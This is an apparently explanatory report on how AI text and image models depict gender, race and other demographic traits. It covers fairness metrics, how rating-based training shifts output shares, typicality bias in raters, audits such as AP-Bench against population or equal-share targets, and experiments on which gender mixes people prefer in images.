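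On race questions, GPT-4o tended to give the same answer each time, and the answer was often wrong. Its evenness was 3.5%, while a model with 54.6% accuracy on every race question could have an evenness of up to 86%. A trade-off with fairness therefore does not explain GPT-4o's weak result on race facts.

The image generators did little better than guessing on facts, with 49% to 58% accuracy on gender and 23% to 30% on race. Some of the race errors may come from the software that labelled the faces, which got race wrong in about 20% of the 100 images checked.

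GPT-4o's overall fairness scores on questions about individuals were 98.4% for gender and 96.2% for race. These figures combine evenness with a measure of consistency, which is high when a model's answers have the same demographic shares from one question to the next:

fairness = 1 − (1 − evenness) × (1 − consistency)

Under this formula, a high score on either part is enough for a high fairness score. A model that answers "male" to every question has an evenness of 0% and a consistency of 100%, so its fairness is 100%. Similarly, on the factual gender questions, the image generator Midjourney had an evenness of only 64.4%, but its consistency of 89.5% raised its fairness to 96.3%.

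Consistency has value because a model that shows the same mix of people for criminals and for homeowners does not link any group to crime. But a model could also be consistent by leaving women out of both, which is erasure. This flaw doesn't explain GPT-4o's scores, because its evenness was also high when measured separately. UCLA NLP's code repository, *Fact-or-Fair*, lists the same combined scores under the new title, so anyone comparing models there needs to look up evenness separately.

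### How training on ratings shifts shares

A model's shares also depend on how developers train it. A language model first learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or score outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the predicted rating for moving away from the starting model, to stop the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

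Write p₀(y) for the starting probability of an output y, p(y) for its new probability and r(y) for its rating. Training then tries to maximise

average rating − β × average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

where both averages are over the new model's outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot help. That requires r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) to be the same for every output, and rearranging gives

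p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof and describes the result as "exponentially tilting" the starting model by the rating. An earlier analysis, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the ratings as the evidence.

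For example, a model might depict chief executives as men 67% of the time and women 33% of the time before training on ratings. If ratings run from 0 to 1, every picture or story with a man gets 0.2 more than one with a woman, and β is 0.1, then the weight for men is exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times the weight for women. The odds of 67 to 33 become about 15 to 1, so the share of men rises to 94%.

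| Rating advantage | β | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 67% | 33% |
| 0.2 for men | 0.2 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.2 for men | 0.1 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.07 for women | 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 for women | 0.1 | 22% | 78% |

Only the ratio of the rating gap to β matters, so halving the penalty has the same effect as doubling the raters' preference. A preference that a survey would barely detect can therefore greatly change the output distribution, in either direction. A gap of 0.2 in favour of women gives 78% women, near the bottom of the range that Zheng and colleagues observed. Ratings could explain their results, but so could hidden instructions or the training text, and we can't identify the cause from the shares alone.

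Equal average ratings for men and women don't guarantee that their shares stay the same. Suppose every male chief executive is rated 0.5, while half of the female ones are rated 0.4 and half 0.6. Both groups average 0.5, but with β at 0.1 the share of women rises from 33% to 43%, because the exponential adds more weight to the 0.6 outputs than it takes from the 0.4 outputs. A developer who compares only average ratings would miss this shift.

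These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training only approximates but which still matters because it is what the developer has asked for. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the optimum itself concentrates on a few outputs, a loss of variety usually called "mode collapse". When a developer sees mode collapse, the algorithm may therefore be working correctly on a badly chosen objective.

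*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to the goal of maximising the average rating, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each rating by the probability of the outcome, so that outcomes occur in proportion to their ratings. If raters score the outcomes "man" and "woman" equally, this method would produce equal shares, while the usual objective would keep the starting 67/33 split. The choice of algorithm can therefore determine whether the target is equal shares or the starting model's shares, even when raters have no preference.

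### Raters prefer typical text

It takes experiments to find out whether people rate stereotypical pictures more highly. For text, there is evidence that people have a more general preference for the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to older findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and find easy to process.

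The researchers tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each response was by the probability that a language model assigned to it before any training on ratings. A response that was one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 or 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating, depending on which of two models measured typicality. If the odds were otherwise even, the more typical response would get the higher rating about 59% of the time.

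Part of this clear preference may be a preference for quality, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often easier to predict. A second test has the same problem. Across four preference datasets, five models without rating-based training gave the preferred response the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. However, the researchers did not match these responses for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset.

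*Verbalized Sampling* also works out what typicality bias would do in training. If raters add a bonus of α × ln p₀(y) to their true opinion of an output, the formula for the optimum becomes

p(y) is proportional to p₀(y)^γ × exp(true rating/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α raises γ above 1, which makes already common outputs more likely and rare ones less likely. The effect is easiest to see when many answers are equally good, because typicality then determines which are favoured. For example, a man and a woman both satisfy a request for a chief executive. If there were just one male and one female output, with starting shares of 67% and 33%, a γ of 2 would raise the share of men to 80% and a γ of 3 to 89%.

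We can't predict a real model's shares just by putting the measured α into the formula. The researchers estimated α from the average probability per word or word fragment, but the formula uses the probability of the whole output, and a character's gender may affect only a few words of it.

Typicality bias also acts on individual outputs, and this can reverse its effect on groups. For example, a starting model might write ten different male chief executives, each 6.7% of the time, and three female ones, each 11% of the time. Men make up 67% of the total, but each woman appears more often than any one man. A γ of 2 reduces the share of men to 55%, and a γ of 4 reduces it to 31%. Sharpening favours stock characters, who need not belong to the majority group. Stock characters are common in AI fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research that lists character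 names among the features that occur orders of magnitude more often in model output than in human writing.

Researchers disagree about which stages of training reduce variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu that traced the loss to training on preferences and found that an earlier stage, in which models imitate example answers, preserved variety. After the full process, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set yielded answers that all meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can increase or decrease variety, and that some models are more varied than the data they should match. It agrees that training on preferences reduces variety, and adds that collecting more preferences doesn't prevent this, because raters prefer typical answers and even a perfect estimate of their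 preferences would include that one.

Developers sometimes replace human raters with AI models, but this may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports evidence that AI judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that training after the first stage makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes which text it prefers as a judge. An AI judge's preference for typical text may therefore come from its earliest training.

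For pictures, developers use automatic scorers, some trained on human ratings. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested these scorers on pairs of pictures in which one fits the prompt and the other is more stereotypical but gets one detail wrong. One prompt asks for an uneducated person in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. The wrong picture shows someone who better fits the stereotype of an uneducated person, but it does not follow the instruction about the book.

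On 300 such pairs depicting people, three scorers trained on human ratings chose the correct picture 34%, 38% and 48% of the time, while a majority of human judges chose it 86% of the time. Two of the scorers did clearly worse than a coin toss. The correct and incorrect pictures were of similar visual quality across the benchmark, so the stereotype probably raised the incorrect pictures' scores. If a developer used one of these scorers to supply r(y), training would shift the shares towards the stereotype even when human judges would have chosen the other picture. The pairs varied religion, nationality and sexual orientation, so the effect could differ in size for gender and race.

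## Audits of model outputs against different targets

Training text, ratings and hidden instructions can all change how often a model depicts each demographic group, so the surest way to learn what it produces is to sample its outputs. An auditor fixes a set of prompts, sends each one many times, labels the gender, race or age of every person in the results, and computes how far the groups' shares are from a target. The auditor's choices at each step can change this distance even if the model stays the same.

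### Measuring the distance

Some audits use total variation distance, the fraction of outputs that would have to change. Others use Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the output distribution and the target with the average of the two. If pᵢ is group i's share of the outputs, qᵢ is its share of the target and mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, then

divergence = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

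The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no group in common.

Suppose every character is a woman and the target is 50% women. The average distribution is 75% women and 25% men. The first sum is log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415. The second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.208. Adding half of each gives a divergence of 0.311. With 77% women the divergence is 0.058, and with 60% it is 0.007. Small misses therefore produce very low scores, and a score above 0.5 indicates a very large miss.

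### AP-Bench

The example of chief executives at the start of this report comes from AP-Bench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built to compare language models with population targets. They asked six models for short stories and character sketches about a doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, CEO or cleaner in 12 places, including the United States, Brazil, Egypt and China. Half the prompts didn't mention demographic traits. The other half required the model to choose and state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. They collected 30 texts for each combination, or 51,840 in total.

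The main scores come only from the prompts that required models to state the traits. Without that requirement, the models usually gave a gender but almost never a race, religion or orientation, so there was too little data on those three traits to score. The scores below therefore describe the traits models give when required to, which may differ from those users see in ordinary stories.

| Model | Race | Religion | Orientation | Average | Average against equal shares | Mean change per cell |
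|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.578 | 0.330 | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.493 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.264 | 0.933 | 0.599 | 0.558 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.380 | 0.231 | 0.913 | 0.508 | 0.462 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.564 | 0.244 | 0.854 | 0.554 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.511 | 0.336 | 0.821 | 0.556 | 0.487 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.574 | 0.344 | 0.901 | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.333 |

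The first four columns give the divergence from population targets. The averages run from 0.508 to 0.606, while a model that matched every target exactly would score at most about 0.033 through chance. The averages exclude gender, for which Zheng and colleagues could use the prompts that didn't mention traits. Gender divergence ranged from 0.116 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.291 for GPT-5.6. A model that made everyone the same gender would score about 0.31, so GPT-5.6 came close to giving each role in each place a single gender.

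Sexual orientation raises the averages most. Because the population targets are 94% to 98% heterosexual, a score of 0.776 requires at least three-quarters of the characters to be non-heterosexual, and a score of 0.933 requires more than nine in ten. Perhaps the models treat heterosexuality as something a writer wouldn't normally state, so they give another orientation when told to state one.

A separate experiment with 6,480 texts shows that asking a model to state a character's trait can change the trait it chooses. Women made up 79% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's characters when prompts didn't mention gender, 48% when prompts required the model to state only gender, and 67% when they required all four traits.

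#### Changing only the target

Zheng and colleagues then kept the texts and labels fixed and replaced each population target with equal shares for every category. All six averages fell, by 0.041 to 0.070. The mean absolute change per cell was much larger, at 0.279 to 0.355, where a cell is one trait for one role, place and format. Some cells moved closer to the target and others further away, so the changes partly cancelled in the averages.

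Two invented cells show how this happens. If a model makes every character in Egypt Muslim, its divergence from the population, which is 95% Muslim, is about 0.02, but its divergence from equal shares for the seven religious categories is 0.69. If a model makes every American character gay or lesbian, its divergence is about 0.93 from the population and 0.55 from equal shares. Someone who switched from the population target to equal shares would therefore rate the first cell as poor instead of nearly perfect, and judge the second less harshly.

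An auditor might count a cell as close enough to the target if its divergence is below a tolerance such as 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. At those tolerances, between 12.8% and 40.0% of cells changed classification when the target changed, depending on the model. A much smaller shift in the target can also change model rankings. With a target weighted 80% to population shares and 20% to equal shares, Llama 4 Maverick overtakes Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Max overtakes Claude Sonnet 5.

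Zheng and colleagues also compared the gender of characters in US stories with the real workforce. Averaged over the six roles, every model was further from the workforce than from the population, by 0.030 to 0.061, but this can reverse for individual jobs. A model that writes only female characters has a distance of 0.31 from the population for any job. Its distance from the workforce is 0.46 for chief executives but only 0.11 for elementary and middle school teachers, most of whom are women.

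### More women, same order

Other audits also find that recent text models often write female characters. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models to begin a story about a person in each of 106 jobs, 75 times per job. They inferred the main character's gender from the name, and the inferred gender matched hand labels in 98.8% of 3,000 stories. Across the models, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 jobs, and men did in five. On average, the share of male characters was 14 to 29 percentage points below the real share of men in those jobs, depending on the model.

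For each model, Chen and colleagues then ranked the jobs by their share of men and compared that ranking with one from US labour statistics and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how strongly they associated each job with men or women. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the labour statistics. Gemini 2.0 Flash ordered about 82% of pairs of jobs the same way as the ratings and 77% the same way as the labour statistics.

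Adding women doesn't necessarily change how jobs rank by their share of women. If a model's share of women rises from 10% to 50% among mechanics and from 60% to 95% among librarians, librarians are still the more female group. A count of all characters would show the increase but not the unchanged association between gender and job. The difference between 82% and 77% is modest, however, and part of it may come from the labour statistics, which combine some jobs, such as "writer" and "author", that people rated separately. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study of four models, also found that models' choices matched people's perceptions better than official job statistics.

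The ranking covers only which jobs women get, not how the stories portray them. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) examined more details, including salaries, by asking four models for over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US jobs. In the official data, men typically earn about $7,600 a year more than women in the same job. In the profiles from three of the four models, the typical gap was zero. That may suit someone who doesn't want to suggest that women's work is worth less, but a designer who used the profiles to study workers' finances would miss a real inequality.

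The profiles also varied too little. In a typical job, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender. In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and in 20 of those the profiles were mostly women. Women are 23% of US chefs but made up 59% to 100% of chefs in the profiles, depending on the model. Truck drivers and construction workers were still mostly men.

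Race followed a different pattern. On average, the models underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Black workers are a much smaller group than White workers, so their 9-point shortfall is a far larger part of their real share. They were missing from the profiles for many jobs but appeared in a few, such as security guard and bus driver. In Gemini 2.5's profiles, 99.9% of housekeepers were Hispanic.

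The 31-point shortfall overstates the error for White workers. US labour statistics also count Hispanic workers under a race, often White, while the models gave fewer than 1% of their profiles more than one label. A profile labelled only "Hispanic" therefore lowers the model's White share, although the official count might include such a worker as White. This difference in counting can't explain the largest gaps, such as Mistral-medium's 84-point shortfall for White biologists, since the model made most of its biologists Asian.

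Gemini 2.5's results also show why variety is a poor substitute for accuracy. Its characters' racial entropy, a measure of variety, was 1.26, close to the workforce's 1.32. But it spread them across groups in the wrong proportions and had the largest estimated shortfall of White workers of the four models.

### Image models

Two image audits from 2026 compared model outputs with different real populations. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham et al., 2026) used US Census data. Its prompts named a surname, a place or a job, as in "a person from Baltimore" or "a person with the last name Charles". These details correlate with race without stating it, and US courts and agencies have long treated such proxies as possible evidence of discrimination. For example, a lender that refuses mortgages by neighbourhood may be excluding people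 by race.

Mucher and colleagues tested three models on 150 prompts, generating 100 images per prompt with each model. The average total variation distance from the census was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. To match the census, about a third of the first two models' images and nearly half of the third's would have to show someone of a different race. The models matched the census much more closely for surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, where the distance was below 0.1.

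All three models under-represented Black people. Imagen 4 Fast fell short of the census share of Black people on every prompt where that share was above 5%. Its share of White people in jobs was also about 20 percentage points too high. Flux Schnell also generally showed too many White people, while Stable Diffusion showed too few and often produced Asian people instead, including as chief executives.

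Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but had the widest range of skin tones, so a developer who wanted varied skin tones might choose it even though it ranks last on accuracy. In all three models, images of Black people resembled one another more than images of other groups did. This could reflect stereotyped depictions, which wouldn't show up in a count of Black faces.

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used the world population as the target. They asked eight image models, four Western and four Chinese, for a portrait of "a person", and generated 1,000 faces with each. They estimate that White people make up about 11% of the world population, but more than 80% of the faces from three models were White. Four models produced mostly men, two produced mostly women and two were fairly balanced. In six models, over 80% of the faces were of people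 aged 20 to 39.

The results for race depended on which population Wei and colleagues used as the benchmark. When they compared the Western models' output with the populations of the United States and Europe, the excess of White faces shrank, and some models came fairly close to the target. Most of the Chinese models still showed too few Asian faces for China. The most robust of these findings is the excess of young adults, which remained in every comparison.

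Auditing one trait at a time can also miss the underrepresentation of a group defined by several traits. FLUX's faces were 36% women and 8.8% Black people, but only 1.9% young Black women. Across the eight models, young Black women averaged 1.3% of faces, compared with about 5.3% of the world population, assuming age, gender and race are independent. Separate audits of gender and race would flag some of these models for other reasons, but they wouldn't show how rarely young Black women appear.

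Adding an emotion to the prompt changed the race and age of the people shown, as well as their expressions. The average share of White faces rose from 49% in plain portraits to 81% in portraits of a "disgusted" person. For an "angry" person, the average share aged 20 to 39 fell from 80% to 40%. The prompt still doesn't specify race or age, but a developer who corrected the shares for plain portraits might not fix them for portraits of angry people.

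### Comparing text and images

The text models in these audits usually over-represented women and, in the worker profiles, under-represented White people. Several image models showed too many White people, and the balance of men and women varied widely from model to model. Both kinds of model under-represented Black people in the audits that used US data.

These patterns have exceptions, such as Stable Diffusion's shortage of White people, and the audits differ in their prompts, targets and labels. Many of the image models are older than the text models in AP-Bench, and Mucher and colleagues chose fast, cheap versions. The difference between the image and text results therefore doesn't show that images are inherently harder to correct.

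Both kinds of model learn from the internet, so the underrepresentation of some groups online can't by itself explain why they make opposite errors. Later training may matter more. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL, released before training on human ratings became common, made 82% of its main characters men, while the newer models they tested mostly wrote women. They suspect that developers' later training caused the change. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and learned from different text, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

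### Simulated survey respondents

In most of these audits, people can reasonably disagree about whether a model should match reality. Accuracy is a clearer goal when researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They give the model a profile, such as a 43-year-old Black man who is slightly liberal and doesn't attend church, and ask it to answer as that person. If the model gives socially desirable answers instead of the ones such people give, the simulated survey is misleading.

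In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) created 5,441 profiles from the demographics of people in a 2020 US election survey. Three models answered ten of the survey's questions as those people. For nine questions, the researchers identified the answer that people would generally consider more socially acceptable, such as more government help with health insurance. They measured how much more the models leaned towards that answer than the human respondents did, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum.

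The average gap was 0.224 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.117 for Llama-3.1-70B. All three models gave answers that were too socially desirable on average, but not on every question. Llama-3.1-70B favoured gay marriage about 17 percentage points less often than the real respondents. Its average gap is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

On all nine questions, the socially desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one, so the gap may partly measure political slant. Two questions, on drug addiction and gender roles, divided left and right only weakly and so better separate desirability from politics, but their results were mixed. On gender roles, for example, Llama-3.1-8B leaned towards the desirable answer by 0.240, while GPT-4.1-mini leaned slightly the other way. People also adjust their survey answers towards what is socially desirable, so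 the models could be further from Americans' private opinions than from their survey responses.

Chapala and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the gap. Asking in neutral wording what "this respondent" would think reduced its average size by 0.065 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.050 for GPT-4.1-mini, but increased it by 0.043 for Llama-3.1-70B. Only the reduction for Llama-3.1-8B was consistent enough across questions to suggest that it would hold for others. Promising that nobody would judge the answers, as survey researchers often do with people, increased GPT-4.1-mini's gap by 0.065.

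González-Bustamante and Verelst (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, compared answers from 189,696 simulated profiles with a Chilean survey and found accuracy above 90% on questions about trust, although accuracy varied widely between questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes earlier work in which the order and labels of the answer options changed models' responses. Accuracy on one survey is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another, and *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers have to establish accuracy for each procedure and use.

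### Labels and categories

An audit depends on its labels, and for an invented face these can record only the race that an observer sees. Mucher and colleagues labelled faces with Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared its labels for 300 images with those of two team members. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each person and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.463, and Gemini often chose "Hispanic" for faces that the people called White, which would make a model's share of White faces look too low.

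Even a fairly accurate labeller can distort the measured share of a small group. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the faces, and the labeller misses 10% of its members and wrongly assigns 10% of the other faces to it. The measured share is then 11.6%, nearly six times the true one, so the audit could report that the model over-represents a group it rarely shows.

Labelling text involves less of this guesswork when a character's traits are explicit. The software that labelled AP-Bench's texts could not infer race from a name or a country. One of the researchers checked it on 432 texts and found that about 90% of its labels were correct and it caught about 94% of the stated traits. When Zheng and colleagues simulated errors in 20% of the labels, the average divergences still ranged from 0.42 to 0.63. Labelling errors of that kind therefore can't explain the large divergences, though a consistent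 bias against one group could distort the results more.

Auditors also have to use the categories in the population data. AP-Bench uses each country's own racial categories, such as Brazil's five official groups, and could score race in only five of the 12 places. Even in those five, 29% of the races given in Claude Sonnet 5's outputs didn't fit an official category. Wei and colleagues found no worldwide count of race, so for most countries they assigned the whole population to one group. They also merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people into "Others" because both their software and human raters often confused these groups, so replacing every Indian face with a Latino one wouldn't change a model's score.

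van der Linden and colleagues could not compare non-binary workers with anything, because the US labour statistics count only men and women. In such audits, a model can leave non-binary people out entirely and still match the target.

The gender balance of outputs can also change with the language of the prompt. In one test for AP-Bench, a DeepSeek model made 68% of its characters women when prompted in English and 43% when prompted in Chinese. The image model Kolors dropped from 46% women in English to 0.3% in Chinese, even though the Chinese prompt was gender-neutral. A model could therefore pass an audit in English but show Chinese-speaking users almost no women.

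Better labels and more languages would make these measurements more reliable, but they wouldn't determine which target to use. Mucher and colleagues point out that about 5% of US lawyers are Black and ask whether a model should reproduce that figure or show a more equal profession. The same audit could serve a school district that wants images to match its local population and one that wants pupils to see more Black lawyers than there are.

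## Experiments on what people prefer and what images do to their beliefs

An audit can show how far a model's outputs are from a target, but not whether users mind or whether the outputs change their beliefs. Researchers studied both questions in image search before text-to-image models were common. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, found that people gave higher ratings to results that matched the stereotype of a job, and that search results slightly changed their beliefs about the job, so results that users prefer could also mislead them.

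### Ratings of image search results

In July 2013 Kay and colleagues collected the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations. They kept 45 occupations after dropping searches that were hard to interpret, such as "dishwasher", which mostly returned machines. Paid workers labelled the gender of the people in each picture, and the researchers compared the gender shares with US labour statistics.

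In nearly half of the occupations, the share of women in the results was within five percentage points of the actual share, according to the University of Washington's account of the research. In some others, women were heavily underrepresented. They made up 11% of chief executives in the results but 27% in the official figures at the time, and 25% of authors in the results but 56% in reality. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% in the results and 50% in reality.

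Overall, the results showed slightly too few women, so an occupation with equal numbers of women and men would have about 45% women in its pictures. The results also seemed to exaggerate each occupation's majority, although this effect fell just short of statistical significance. Both errors reduced the number of women shown in jobs held mostly by men, but they roughly cancelled out in jobs held mostly by women.

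Raters scored the top eight pictures of men and the top eight of women for each job, and judged people of the job's majority gender more professional, competent and trustworthy. This was partly because the pictures themselves differed. Many pictures of female construction workers, for example, showed models in skimpy costumes and hard hats. The raters' own stereotypes may also have lowered the minority gender's scores, but the data can't separate the two causes.

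Kay and colleagues then tested whether the gender mix itself affects perceived quality, using the earlier ratings to adjust for differences between individual pictures. They showed each participant eight pictures per job and varied the gender mix, using sets such as all men, half women, or the proportions of the real workforce. Each participant saw only one mix per job, which made it harder to guess that the study was about gender. Participants picked one picture for an imaginary business presentation and rated how well the whole set matched the search term.

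Participants favoured the majority gender on both measures. The odds that they would pick a given picture of a gender rose by roughly 5% to 10% for every 10-percentage-point increase in that gender's share of the job. The effect on ratings was larger. In a job where 20% of workers are women, the paper's statistical model implies that a set of eight men had three to four times the odds of a higher rating than a set of eight women. Replacing a set that matched the workforce with an equal split lowered the odds of a higher rating by only about a third, a much smaller drop than a complete reversal produced. Women and men gave similar ratings.

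#### What the 7% shift means

In the last study, participants estimated the share of women in various jobs, waited two weeks, looked at a manipulated set of pictures and immediately estimated again. Their first estimates were good, and the official shares explained about 72% of the variation in them. The second estimates followed this formula, in percentage points:

second estimate = 7.4 + 0.070 × share of women shown + 0.803 × first estimate

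Kay and colleagues summarise the effect as a shift of about 7%, which is the weight people gave to the pictures, not an average change of seven points. Someone who sees only women will give an estimate 7 points higher than someone with the same first estimate who sees only men. Raising the share of women shown from 33% to 50% adds 1.2 points to the estimate.

Kay and colleagues take no position on whether search engines should match the workforce, balance the genders or exaggerate stereotypes to please users. They expect balanced results to get lower ratings at first, but the ratings might recover if people gradually came to see the jobs as more equal.

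### Which mix people call appropriate

Kay and colleagues inferred preferences from ratings, whereas Richter and colleagues asked 719 US participants about the gender mix directly. The participants were representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity. Each first answered 15 questions about American society, such as how many of every ten firefighters are men. Six questions were about roles in the experiment, and the other nine covered topics such as depression to disguise its purpose.

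The researchers then assigned each participant one role and asked which of 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people, with zero to ten women, had the appropriate mix. Half the participants saw the number of women rise from picture to picture, and half saw it fall. The roles were CEO, firefighter, nurse, "kindergartner", thief and terrorist. Participants thought only 21% of kindergartners were men, so they probably took the word to mean a teacher, not a child.

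Across all six roles, 26% of answers exactly matched the share the participant had given earlier. Another 5% chose an equal split when the participant believed one gender was in the majority, and 12% reversed the majority. About half kept the same majority gender but changed its share, including the 14% of all answers that asked for the typical gender alone.

Two-thirds of the answers that changed the size of the majority changed it by exactly 10 percentage points, the smallest step available. Richter and colleagues suggest that some of these participants meant to repeat their earlier estimate but had forgotten it, so the true share who wanted a match may be above 26%. This is plausible, but forgetting should produce errors in both directions, and the answers about chief executives leaned in one direction.

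| Role | Same mix as believed | Fewer of the majority gender | More of the majority gender | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 18% | 64% | 12% | 6% |
| Firefighter | 32% | 28% | 37% | 3% |
| Nurse | 26% | 50% | 18% | 6% |
| "Kindergartner" | 30% | 32% | 33% | 5% |
| Terrorist | 24% | 39% | 32% | 4% |
| Thief | 26% | 30% | 31% | 13% |

The "fewer" column includes people who wanted an equal split or a reversed majority. The last column covers people who believed the role was evenly split or named the wrong gender as the majority.

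#### Do users prefer reality?

The paper's title says that users prefer AI to reflect "real over idealized gender proportions". This fairly summarizes the average preferences, which for every role were on the same side of 50% as participants' beliefs about the real proportions. But participants could only match what they believed the real proportions to be, and they underestimated women's share of chief executives by 13 percentage points.

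The title also fits some roles better than others. For chief executives, 64% of participants wanted a female majority, an equal split or a smaller male majority than they believed existed, and only 18% wanted a match. The paper's categories can obscure this. A participant who believed that 20% of chief executives were women and wanted 40% would count as favouring neither equal shares nor the over-representation of women. That is still a corrective target, because the participant wanted women to appear twice as often as they believed was true in real life.

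For firefighters, the average preference was close to the average belief, partly because opposite answers cancelled out. More than a third of participants wanted an even larger male majority, while 28% wanted a smaller one or none. A model that matched the average belief would come close to participants' average preference, but about two-thirds of them would not get the mix they chose.

Participants asked for balance more often for chief executives and nurses than for firefighters, and it isn't clear why. People may see the shortage of women in top jobs as unfair and regard firefighting differently, but the researchers did not ask for reasons. Requests for balance did not reliably depend on whether a role was mostly male or whether participants viewed it as morally good, though six roles are too few to rule out either effect.

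Participants with low and high scores on a sexism questionnaire had a similar preference for the proportions they believed to be real. Men and women both wanted about 14 percentage points fewer male chief executives than they thought there were. People who believed a role had 10 points more men wanted pictures with about 4.5 to 7 points more men, depending on how the analysis accounted for differences between roles.

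That relationship doesn't prove that beliefs cause preferences. A better test would be to tell half the participants the official share of female chief executives, 33.0%, before they choose a mix. If participants want pictures to match reality, learning this figure should raise the share of women they prefer. If they like a mix of about one-third women whatever the true share is, their preference should hardly change.

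Richter and colleagues tested only gender and only Americans, so their results may not extend to race or to other countries. Participants also weren't choosing pictures for a particular use, and someone designing a recruitment poster might want a different mix from someone illustrating a news article. Since the 11 pictures differed mainly in gender, participants could easily tell that the choice was about gender, and some may have chosen an answer to look fair-minded. Kay and colleagues' ratings, which are less open to this problem, also favoured the majority gender.

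### People missing from the pictures

A representative survey includes too few members of small groups to show much about their preferences. A group that makes up 1% of the population would account for about seven of Richter and colleagues' 719 participants, or roughly one per role. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) instead sought out users of different nationalities and genders and asked how a model depicted people like them.

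The researchers first showed 133 crowdworkers 50 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had made of "a person". Each worker ranked 20 of them by how closely they matched the worker's expectations. The researchers also calculated how similar each picture was to the other 49, to measure how typical it was of the model's output.

Pictures typical of the model's output were often not what people expected. The third most typical one appeared in 74 of the 133 rankings, and 39 workers put it in last place. The picture that workers most often put near the top was only the 40th most typical. Just 14 workers ranked that picture first, so they also disagreed with each other about what a person should look like. The similarity score reflects everything visible in a picture, including pose and lighting, so the mismatch may have little to do with race or gender.

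The researchers also interviewed 14 users and showed them pictures of people who shared their nationality or gender. Several complained that the pictures were inaccurate. A British woman expected the prompt "a person from the UK" to produce a rough split between men and women, but saw mostly men. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody to identify with among 50 pictures of Canadian men. Matching the population would have partly addressed both complaints, so the people harmed by a model's outputs don't always want it to show an idealised society.

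Some interviewees accepted that they belonged to a minority and asked only to appear occasionally. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh said, "We're small but we're there." An Indian man from a city understood why most of the 50 pictures showed rural people, but had hoped to see someone like himself in one or two.

Demographic accuracy would not guarantee even that much. If a group is 1% of the population and a model draws each picture independently, a set of 50 will leave the group out 61% of the time. A developer could reserve one place in every 50 for the group. This would double the group's share but change only a small part of the set. It is a much weaker requirement than equal shares, and probably few other users would notice.

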